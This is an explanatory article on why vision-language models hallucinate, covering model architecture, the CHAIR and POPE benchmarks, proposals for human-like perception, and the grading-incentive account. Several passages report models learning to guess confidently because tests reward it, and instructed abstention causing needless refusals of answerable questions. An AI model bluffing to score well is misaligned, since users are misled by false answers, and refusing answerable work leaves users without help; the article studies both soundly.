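# Making AI perception more human-like to reduce hallucinations: proposals and evidence

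## How vision-language models see, and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. The models sometimes report things that the image does not show, and researchers call these errors visual hallucinations. Some researchers propose reducing them by making the model's perception more like a person's. They would train the model on people's judgments of which things are alike, on records of where people look or on brain recordings, or let it learn from experience as a child does. Researchers often conflate the claim that human-like perception makes a model more robust, meaning steadier when images are unfamiliar or altered, with the claim that it makes the model hallucinate less.

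*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. A captioning model called Neural Baby Talk described her as talking on the phone while sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the picture. Another model, TopDown, correctly wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone. Yet on CIDEr, a standard metric that compares a caption with captions people wrote for the same image, the caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 and the accurate one scored 0.54. Both models are older than today's VLMs, but VLMs make the same kind of error.

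### From pixels to words

Most current large VLMs have three parts that run in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. An adapter (many papers call it a projector) converts those lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes at each step of image processing in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The model cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 64 rows of 64 squares, called patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder, a network with about 417 million parameters, produces one list of numbers for each of these 4,096 patches. Vo (2026) explains in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* that encoders of this type first convert the pixels of each patch separately, then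 refine each patch's list using all the other patches. Gemma 3 next averages neighboring lists to produce a grid of 16 by 16. These 256 lists are the image's visual tokens (a token is the unit a language model works in, usually a word or part of a word). Each visual token covers a block of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small object shares its token with whatever surrounds it.

The adapter can be very simple. In LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, it is a single table of trained numbers, a matrix $W$. If $Z$ stands for the encoder's output and $H$ for the visual tokens, then

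$$H = W \cdot Z$$

and each list in $H$ has the same length as the lists by which the language model stands for words. Other models use slightly more machinery. A common design, which *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) describes, joins each two-by-two group of neighboring lists and passes it through a small two-layer network, which returns one token. After that the image gets no special treatment. In Qwen2.5-VL, a Chinese open-weight model, the visual tokens simply sit in the language model's input like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. A few models go further and drop the separate encoder: Fuyu-8B feeds raw patches through one linear conversion straight into the language model.

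The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. With $V$ for the visual tokens, $T$ for the user's text and $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the answer, the probability of a whole answer $Y$ of $L$ tokens is

$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

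Each factor in this product depends on both the image and the words generated so far. After writing "a woman sitting on a", the model has to continue with something to sit on, and its language prior, which is what it expects from text alone, may supply "bench" even when the photograph shows no bench. No separate step checks the word against the image.

Developers also differ in which of the three parts they train together. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA from an existing encoder, CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions, and an existing language model, Vicuna. They kept the encoder fixed and first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. For the chatbot version, they then trained $W$ and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. Qwen2.5-VL's developers later trained all three parts together. So anyone who wants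 LLaVA's encoder to represent images more as people do has to add a training step.

### Kinds of visual hallucination

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. In the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort the errors in one sample description into three kinds. The description mentions benches, a fence and clouds that are not in the picture, and these are object hallucinations. Calling some blossoms pink when they are another color is an attribute hallucination. Saying that people are standing around a woman and watching her, when the people are in the picture but not doing that, is a relation hallucination.

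Some real errors fit more than one category. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a photograph of a full refrigerator and asked whether it held strawberry-flavored yogurt. LLaVA answered yes, but the refrigerator contained yogurt and strawberries, not strawberry-flavored yogurt. This error could count as reporting an absent object or as giving the wrong attribute to a yogurt that was there.

Most of this research does not count omissions as hallucinations. Bai and colleagues give the practical reason that human judges mind an incorrect statement more than a missing detail. However, this convention lets a model lower its error rate by describing less.

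Factual errors in text-only answers differ from errors about an image. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, there is no image to compare the answer with, so it has to be checked against facts about the world. VLMs can make this sort of mistake too. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that identified the glass pyramid of the Louvre in Paris as the Egyptian pyramids. The survey classes this as a hallucination of factuality (the answer contradicts established knowledge), not of faithfulness (the answer contradicts the image). Proposals about perception are aimed mainly at faithfulness, since a model that perceives a pyramid accurately may still not know which pyramid it is.

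Papers also classify some errors differently. Chen and colleagues treat a wrong count of objects as an object error, while Bai and colleagues and *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) treat it as an attribute error. Rates for each kind of error therefore hold only within one paper's scheme. In *HALP* (2026), which averages over eight VLMs, attribute errors occurred in 11.92% of cases and object errors in 7.94%. Most research has still focused on objects, partly because it is easier to check whether a photograph contains a dog than whether the dog looks tired.

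### CHAIR and POPE

Two measures of object hallucination recur throughout this field. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018. A model captions a set of photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have labeled 80 kinds of object. A program picks out the words in each caption that refer to any of the 80, using a list of synonyms so that "player", for example, counts as a person. It then checks them against the labels and against captions that people wrote for the same photograph. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

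$$\text{CHAIR per object} = \frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR per caption} = \frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows everything in the caption "A man and a dog sit on a couch beside a laptop and a cup" except the cup. One of the five named objects is absent, so the per-object score is 1/5, or 20%. The per-caption score counts the whole caption as faulty. If three more captions each name five objects and contain no errors, the per-caption score for all four is 1/4, or 25%, while the per-object score falls to 1/20, or 5%.

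Caption length strongly affects both numbers. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tested models on the standard set of photographs and found per-object scores from 5.4% to 12.9%. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B, all fairly small open-weight models. Current models write paragraphs, whereas the older ones wrote one short sentence, and hallucinations become more likely as a description gets longer, so the higher scores don't show that models have become worse at seeing.

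Even a small change in the prompt can shift the hallucination score. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the model mPLUG-Owl for "a short caption" of each image and then for "a brief description". The second prompt produced captions nearly three times as long, and the per-object score rose from 14.8% to 30.2%.

CHAIR also depends on matching words, which leads to predictable errors. It counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair. A caption that describes people "waiting for the train" mentions a train without asserting that one is there. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) aims to separate cases like this from real errors. CHAIR also misses a caption that calls a white blossom pink, because it checks only whether objects are present.

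Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It tests a model with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of using captions. Half of the questions concern objects that are present and half concern absent ones. The testers choose the absent objects at random, by how common they are across the whole collection (the popular setting), or by how often they appear together with the objects in the photograph (the adversarial setting). If a photograph shows a desk with a laptop but no mouse, a good adversarial question would be "Is there a mouse in the image?"

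Half the questions have yes as the correct answer, so a model that always answers yes gets 50% right. Some early VLMs did barely better. In the random setting, the original LLaVA answered yes to about 95% of the questions and had an accuracy of 54%. The format is easy to adapt to other kinds of error. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test with questions such as whether the dog is red, or whether it is standing on the table, in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*.

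Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, found only a weak connection between how well a model does on POPE and how accurately it describes pictures. They had 11 VLMs describe photographs in detail, and used separate language models to judge which objects each description implied were present, which avoids most of CHAIR's trouble with word matching. The correlation between the models' ranking on this test and their ranking on POPE was 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. From LLaVA-1.3 to LLaVA-1.5, for example, the F1 score on POPE (which combines how often a "yes" is right with how many of the present objects the model confirms) rose from 73.0 to 86.1. But in free descriptions, the share of named objects that were really in the picture fell from about 80% to 70%, averaged over kinds of object.

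In POPE, the question names the object and the model only has to confirm or deny it, so a general bias toward yes greatly lowers the model's score, and correcting that bias greatly raises it. When describing an image, the model chooses which objects to mention and how many. Kaul and colleagues show a model that correctly denied, when asked, that there were apples or oranges in a photograph of bananas, but then included both in its description of the same photograph. Caption scores can also mislead, since a model that names one object correctly and describes every other image as "A natural scene" gets a perfect CHAIR score. A training method that appears to reduce hallucination may therefore only have made the model answer no more often, which can raise POPE scores, or write less, which can lower CHAIR scores, without improving its perception.

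### Representations, and the meanings of "human-like"

The lists of numbers inside a VLM are its representations of images and words. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distances and angles work in it as they do on paper. Two things that a model represents as similar are two points that lie close together, or in nearly the same direction from the origin. The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity:

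$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As a simple example, suppose a model represents a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (2, 1) and a truck as (−1, 3). The cosine similarity is 7/√50, or about 0.99, for the cat and dog, and 0 for the cat and truck. The cat is therefore closer to the dog than to the truck, which matches how most people would group them.

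Training shapes the space but does not guarantee such an arrangement. An encoder could place a dog on grass nearer to a cow on grass than to a dog on a sofa. Researchers also compare whole arrangements with each other. They use the term "vision-language alignment" when they compare how similarly a vision model and a language model arrange the same concepts. This comparison involves no human data.

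"Human-like" has four senses in this field, and a model could be human-like in one but not the others. The first is human alignment of representations (distinct from alignment with human values), which means that the model's similarities between things match those that people judge, for example when both pick the same odd one out of three images. Second, a model can give most weight to the parts of an image where people's eyes settle. The third sense, brain alignment, is the degree to which a model's representations predict brain activity recorded while people view the same images or read the same text. Fourth, a model can predict how the world behaves, which requires a world model, an internal model of how an environment is arranged and how it changes.

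## The arguments for human-like representations and the main rival explanation

### The shortcut argument

Most people can tell that a photograph of a hairless Sphynx cat shows a cat. Many AI vision systems would mistake the cat for an elephant because of its gray, wrinkled skin, according to *AI doesn’t ‘see’ the way that you do*, a 2026 essay by Robbins, Daggett and Hout for the news site The Conversation. The three study human and machine perception, and they blame how developers train such systems.

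Developers grade a system of this kind only on whether its label is right. The system can therefore use any visual pattern that goes with the right label in the training photographs, and skin texture may be enough to separate cats from elephants. Such a pattern is a shortcut, and it fails on a hairless cat. Robbins and her co-authors also describe cases with higher stakes. A driver recognizes a stop sign covered in stickers by its shape and surroundings, but a system that relies on pixel patterns may group it with billboards. A system that reads medical scans may learn to link a disease with the source of the scan instead of with visible signs of the disease.

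People, in contrast, fit each new thing into what they already know. Someone who learns what an elephant is connects it with other animals, and with sizes and habitats. People judge a coffee mug to be similar to a glass of water because they drink from both, even though the two look different. They also group things differently depending on their purpose. A mug goes next to other drinkware in a cupboard, but next to anything of a suitable size in a moving box.

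The proposed remedy is to teach models these relations directly. Researchers show people three images, ask which two are most alike, and add the answers to the model's training, as in Google DeepMind's AligNet project. The proposal does not require a model to process information exactly as people do. The predicted effect on errors is modest. A system closer to human perception might still mistake the hairless cat for a tiger, but probably not for an elephant.

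### From better categories to fewer hallucinations

Neither this essay nor Robbins's *AI's vision problem*, the version that the University of Richmond published, mentions hallucinations. The conclusion that human-like representations would make a VLM hallucinate less depends on four further claims.

- **VLM encoders have the shortcut problem too.** The essay is about systems that learn from labels, but CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, learned from captions. A caption like "a dog asleep on a sofa" contains some of the relations that a bare label leaves out. CLIP may still have learned shortcuts, but the essay's argument does not establish this.
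- **Similarity judgments teach a general lesson.** The training has to change how the encoder represents images that nobody judged. Experiments can test this, and several have.
- **Errors become rarer as well as milder.** The essay's example supports only the milder kind of error. A model that calls a cat a tiger has still made a false statement about the image, and CHAIR counts a dog reported in place of a cat exactly as it counts a truck.
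- **The improvement reaches the answer.** The language prior may still supply a bench that is not in the photograph, and a better arrangement of cats and elephants in the encoder may do nothing about it.

The essay simply assumes the last two claims. They also mark the difference between robustness and hallucination, because a model could recognize altered stop signs much more reliably and still describe a bench that isn't on the street.

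### The study behind a press claim

The Debrief reported in *Artificial Intelligence is Learning to ‘Think’ More Like Humans, New Research Suggests* that AI that works more like the human mind may hallucinate less. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit, reposted the article. The study behind it, *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024), involved no language model and no descriptions of images.

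Rafiei and his colleagues showed 60 people handwritten digits from 1 to 8, partly hidden by visual noise, for 0.3 seconds each. The participants chose a digit and then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Each saw 480 different images twice, some with light noise and some with heavy noise, and had to aim for speed on some trials and accuracy on others.

The researchers' network, RTNet, processes an image several times. On each pass it draws a new set of connection strengths from a range learned in training, so the results vary slightly. It adds up the evidence for each digit and answers when one total reaches a threshold. Harder images usually need more passes, so the number of passes is something like a human response time.

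RTNet behaved like the participants in several ways. When shown the same image twice, people changed their answer 36% of the time and RTNet did so 20% of the time. Three rival networks never changed their answers under fixed settings. RTNet's accuracy, response times and confidence on individual images also correlated with the participants'.

However, the researchers adjusted the noise for each network until its overall accuracy matched that of the people, so the comparison could not show that human-like decisions are more accurate overall. The link to hallucinations comes from an analogy in Georgia Tech's press release, *A New Neural Network Makes Decisions Like a Human Would*. According to the release, language models make up answers when they have none, whereas most people admit that they don't know, so a more human-like network can prevent the problem. But the participants had to choose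 a digit every time, so the experiment didn't test whether they would admit to not knowing. RTNet's confidence ratings are the most relevant part of the work because a system could use such ratings to decide when to decline to answer, but the experiment didn't test this use.

### Why human alignment could help a model learn

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from human-like representations. Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. They compare a model and its human teacher to an alchemist and a modern chemist watching the same experiment. The alchemist would learn little because he represents the materials so differently from the chemist.

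Their theory models this as a guessing game. Alice, the teacher, sees a new object that Bob, the student, cannot see. Both already know a set of other objects, and Bob has to work out where the new one belongs among them. Alice can only answer questions of the form "Is it closer to $x$ than to $y$?" She answers using her own representations, and Bob interprets her answers using his.

Each answer carries one bit of information if their representations agree. Suppose that they disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of such comparisons. From Bob's side, this is like a noisy telephone line that turns a yes into a no, or a no into a yes, with probability $\epsilon$. Information theory gives the amount of usable information that is left in each answer:

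$$C_\epsilon = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

With $n$ known objects in a space of $d$ dimensions, Bob needs at least on the order of $d \log n$ usable bits, which takes on the order of $d \log n / C_\epsilon$ answers. If he and Alice disagree on 10% of comparisons, each answer gives him about 0.53 usable bits, and he needs almost twice as many answers as a perfectly aligned student. At 30% disagreement, he needs more than eight times as many as that student. At 50%, the answers give him no information, since he could do as well by tossing a coin.

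Once disagreement passes 50%, the answers become useful again. A student who disagrees with Alice on 90% of comparisons gets the same 0.53 bits per answer as one who disagrees on 10%, provided he knows that most answers are reversed, because he can reverse them back. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning from few examples, in which strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models both do well and those in the middle do badly. Ordinary labels can be rewritten as comparisons of this kind, so the same should hold for models that learn from labels.

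Sucholutsky and Griffiths checked the prediction on 491 existing image classifiers, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The classifiers most and least aligned with people did better at few-shot learning than those in the middle. The pattern also appeared when they tested the classifiers on unusual images. The table gives the average accuracy of the five most aligned models, the five closest to average and the five least aligned, by one of their three measures of alignment.

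| Test images | Highest alignment | Average alignment | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but each group has only five models, and the averages do not correct for how good the models are in general. Across all 491 models, after correcting for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlation between these scores and a model's distance from average alignment (in either direction) was only about 0.17 to 0.24. The experiment also treats the average of the 491 models as the middle, while the theory puts the worst point at disagreement on half of all comparisons, and these may not be the same. The results at the low end may also partly reflect particular designs, because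 all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for these benefits. "Sufficient" is a strong word for a correlation, since they compared finished models and did not make any model more aligned. Their result also implies that moving a poorly aligned model toward human judgments could make it worse before it gets better. They add that human representations may not help in fields such as protein folding, where people have no useful intuitions.

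The argument supports the claim about robustness much more directly than the claim about hallucination. It concerns how many examples a learner needs to classify an object. It has no rule for when a model should decline to answer, and the classifiers in the experiment had to label every image.

### Errors from statistics and from grading

According to the main rival explanation, that missing rule is the central problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that models produce falsehoods for ordinary statistical reasons and that developers then reward them for guessing. This account does not involve human-like perception, and the paper's examples are mainly questions of fact.

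The statistical part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Kalai and his co-authors prove that this stage would lead to errors even if the text contained none. They compare writing an answer with an easier task, which is to look at a possible answer and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can do the easier task, because it gives every possible answer a probability, and one can count those above a certain threshold as valid. If the model often misjudges validity, it must also produce errors when it writes:

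$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of validity judgments the model gets wrong on a test set that is half valid answers and half random errors. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and wrong answers. $\delta$ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is also small, and the error rate is at least about twice the rate of misjudgments.

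Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts because no pattern predicts them. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It should rarely get Einstein's wrong, since many texts mention it. Consistent with this, *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make up information about it.

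Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Language models receive words in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Hallucinations are still not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The second part of the account concerns why models still guess after developers have refined them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Students guess on such exams rather than leave blanks, and models that developers select for high scores do the same.

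The arithmetic is simple. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, then

$$\text{expected score} = p - (1-p)L$$

Suppose the model is 60% sure and a wrong answer costs 3 points. Its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should abstain. Without a penalty, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6, and the model should make it. With a penalty of 1 point it should still guess, for an expected 0.2. In general, answering pays only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2.)

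Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave only partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy, which gives no credit for declining, puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

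Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a way to change the incentive. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions and tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and the system replied "I don't know" if the answers disagreed. This cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, with the equivalent of a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time, even though the questions stated the penalty.

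This experiment shows that whether a remedy looks worthwhile can depend on the scoring rule. It does not show how much of the models' guessing came from past grading. Training experiments address that question more directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers from text models without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

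Kalai and colleagues also explain human honesty differently from Georgia Tech's press release. They say that students bluff in exams too, and that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where mistakes have consequences. On this view, a model could perceive exactly as people do and still guess if its developers reward guessing.

### How far the account reaches images

The mathematics applies to images in principle, because the question in the theory can include a picture. The 2026 article notes that a model can represent images as sequences of tokens, just as it does text. But the argument about arbitrary facts applies only partly to images. OpenAI compares labeling pet photographs as cats or dogs, which a system can learn to do reliably, with labeling them with each pet's birthday, which no system could. Most questions about visual hallucination, such as whether there is a bench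 in the photograph, are like the first task. They don't concern arbitrary facts, because the answer is in the image.

The argument about poorly suited models applies more directly. Letter counting fails because the model receives chunks instead of letters, and a small object that shares a visual token with its surroundings may be hard to make out for a similar reason. Better representations could reduce such misjudgments and so lower the minimum error rate in the formula. The two explanations are partly compatible, since perception affects how often a model lacks a reliable answer and grading affects how it responds when it lacks one.

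Visual tests also differ in how they grade models. POPE has no option to abstain, so an unsure model has to guess, whereas CHAIR rewards a cautious model for writing less. Caption hallucinations may therefore result more from other rewards. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and models learn to produce them.

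*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) applied the argument about incentives to images. In one example, the model correctly describes capsules as unlabeled, then declares the scene clearly safe and offers advice as if they were vitamins. It saw the image correctly, so more human-like perception would not have helped.

Researchers trained the small model Qwen 3.5 2B in two ways. One version was rewarded only for its final response, and the other got separate rewards for describing the image accurately and for judging whether that description justified a conclusion. On 931 questions about ambiguous images, the untrained model declined to answer because of the ambiguity 48.7% of the time. The rate was 48.3% for the version rewarded only for its final response and 61.6% for the version with separate rewards. On clear images, the two versions were about equally accurate.

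The result depends somewhat on the grading. When the researchers had the responses scored using different instructions, even the reward for final responses raised abstention on ambiguous images, from 21.8% to 72.5%. The separate rewards still did better, with 91.1% abstention and fewer needless refusals on clear, safe images (4.8% against 11.7%). An AI model judged all the responses, no people checked which images were ambiguous, and the researchers did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

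Simply telling a VLM to abstain is less selective. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that this instruction makes models refuse more unanswerable questions but also more answerable ones. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) tests whether models detect on their own that an image does not contain enough evidence, and whether training them to abstain harms their ordinary visual skills.

### The objection that people also fill gaps

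Human perception is an unreliable record of what is there. The brain uses expectations to interpret incomplete signals, and Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, argues that this sometimes creates false perceptions, much as prediction leads language models to make false statements. In the motion aftereffect, people who stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upward. Many people also remember the Monopoly man with a monocle, which he never had. According to an article from the AI Accelerator Institute, this is because people expect a rich, old-fashioned gentleman with a top hat and cane to have one. The invented bench in the caption of the woman on the phone looks like the same kind of error. If so, a model that copied human perception might make the same mistake.

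One reply is that the resemblance is superficial. People take mental shortcuts to save effort as they make sense of the world, according to a 2023 article from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, while a language model fills gaps by predicting likely words. Human expectations about a scene also come from seeing and handling things, which is part of why the AI researcher Yann LeCun wants models to learn from the world as children do. A VLM's language prior comes from text, so training on human judgments of images would not obviously strengthen it.

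Another reply is that researchers can choose what to copy. Similarity judgments, for example, record how people group things they can see clearly, not what they misremember. Marcus makes the general point in *Humans versus Machines* that the aim of AI is not to recreate people, faults included. Robbins and colleagues likewise propose borrowing principles from human perception rather than reproducing all of it.

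Selective copying is possible, but the useful and harmful parts may be hard to separate. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models trained on human data may reflect or even amplify people's social biases. Copying how people group things could also increase hallucination. In the shortcut argument, grouping things by use and everyday context is a human strength. A person who groups this way may well place a computer mouse close to a laptop, but POPE's adversarial questions test exactly such pairs. A model that learned this closeness from people might become more likely to wrongly report a mouse beside a laptop. Its accuracy on the adversarial questions would then fall, even if its accuracy on questions about randomly chosen objects improved.

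## Experiments on where visual hallucinations arise

More human-like perception can prevent a hallucination only if faulty perception helped to cause it. Suppose a VLM reports a mouse beside a laptop on a desk that has no mouse. The encoder may have produced nearly the same numbers for this desk as for a desk with a mouse. Or the encoder may have distinguished the two desks, but the adapter passed on the difference in a form the language model could not use. Or the language model may have received usable evidence that was outweighed by its language prior. Because all three faults lead to the same answer, researchers tell them apart by either changing one part of a model and counting the errors, or searching its internal representations for the evidence it needed.

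### Better and worse vision

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that the language prior, the usual starting point for explaining object hallucination, does not explain every case. They also describe visual-origin hallucination, in which the encoder extracts the wrong features or the features fit the matching text badly. They expect it mostly in short answers, where the model has written little text that could mislead it.

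To test this, they changed the input or the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured its average accuracy over POPE's three settings.

| Change | POPE accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| Visual noise added to the image | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Image shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% | 24.9% |
| Weaker encoder (a smaller CLIP) | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% | 13.6% |

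The stronger encoder lowered the error rate by 2.2 percentage points, which is about 14% of the original errors.

Degrading the image shows that the model's answers depend on it, but not that poor perception causes the errors on clear images. Replacing the encoder is more informative because the images stay the same. However, LLaVA's language model needs an adapter trained for the new encoder, so the 14% must be attributed to the encoder and adapter together. SigLIP and CLIP also differ in size and training method, and SigLIP was not chosen for its similarity to human perception. The other 86% of errors do not necessarily come from the language model, because SigLIP has weaknesses of its own.

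Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of faulty vision in LLaVA's ordinary errors. They asked it ten POPE-style questions about each photograph, then compared 500 photographs on which it got everything right with 500 on which it made a mistake. The cosine similarity between the model's representations of a photograph and of its human-written caption averaged 0.158 in the first group and −0.122 in the second. They also mapped which regions of the image most influenced each answer. Compared with right answers, influence in wrong answers was more spread out when the object was present and more concentrated when it was absent, sometimes on something that looked like the object. These are correlations, and a cluttered photograph could both match its caption poorly and lead to mistakes.

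Work on spatial questions suggests the same conclusion as the encoder swap. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in controlled variants of LLaVA, using other training objectives for the encoder and providing better information about each image patch's position improved spatial reasoning but did not resolve its failures.

### Contrastive fine-tuning on altered images

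Xu and colleagues used their diagnosis to develop a training method called adversarial contrastive fine-tuning. It starts with a photograph about which the model answers correctly. A program then adjusts the pixels over 100 steps, changing each by at most 16 out of 255 brightness levels, so that the model hallucinates and gives the wrong answer. The original and the altered copy look almost the same to a person.

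Training then pulls the text for the object toward the original image and pushes it away from the altered one. If $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the text and the original, and $s^-$ the similarity between the text and the altered copy, the penalty for one pair is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.05, controls how much small differences matter. If the two similarities are equal, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the original's similarity is higher by 0.05, and rises to 1.31 if the altered copy's is higher by the same amount. A second, ordinary penalty for wrong words preserves the model's ability to write.

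With 6,000 training samples, half of them altered images, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1%, removing about a quarter of its errors. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached only 85.1%. When the researchers paired each photograph with a random unrelated one, accuracy in the adversarial setting fell to 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing. When they replaced the altered images with false captions written by GPT-5.5, average accuracy was 84.9%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works by correcting vision.

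In another of their comparisons, standard adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand altered images, raised accuracy only to 84.8%. Robustness to such changes therefore did little to reduce hallucination here without the contrast between image and text.

However, the gain cannot be attributed to the encoder alone, because training also updated the adapter and the language model, with a learning rate for the language model 20 times the encoder's. The benefit was also small for free-form descriptions, where CHAIR's per-object score fell from 14.2% to 13.7% and its per-caption score from 50.8% to 49.4%. Xu and colleagues explain the small benefit by the stronger influence of language priors on long text.

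The models also differed in a way that accuracy does not show. In the adversarial setting, the published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes to about 35% of questions about absent objects before training and 22% after. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in the same setting rose from 86.4% to 87.7% because it recognized more of the objects that were present, but the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed also rose, from about 5% to 10%. Its object hallucinations therefore roughly doubled under the usual definition, which does not count omissions.

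### What unchanged encoders already contain

In *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, Oh and Hwang (2025) argue that the evidence is already in the encoder's output, so a better encoder may be unnecessary. Earlier researchers had blamed CLIP after a test in which it had to pick the accurate caption for an image from a set where the others contained hallucinations. It succeeded only about 10–20% of the time.

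Oh and Hwang left CLIP unchanged and altered only how they used its scores. CLIP normally gives one score for how well a whole sentence matches an image. They also scored every noun in the sentence separately and took the average:

$$F(s) = \frac{S(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} S(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Here $S$ is CLIP's score, $s$ is the sentence, and $n_1, \ldots, n_N$ are its nouns. For one street scene, the ordinary score was higher for a caption that described a woman and two children with a tennis racket but added a car and a chair. The new score was higher for a caption without the additions, because "car" and "chair" match the image badly on their own. Accuracy rose from 22.6% to 62.2% on photographs from COCO, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on a set with less familiar objects.

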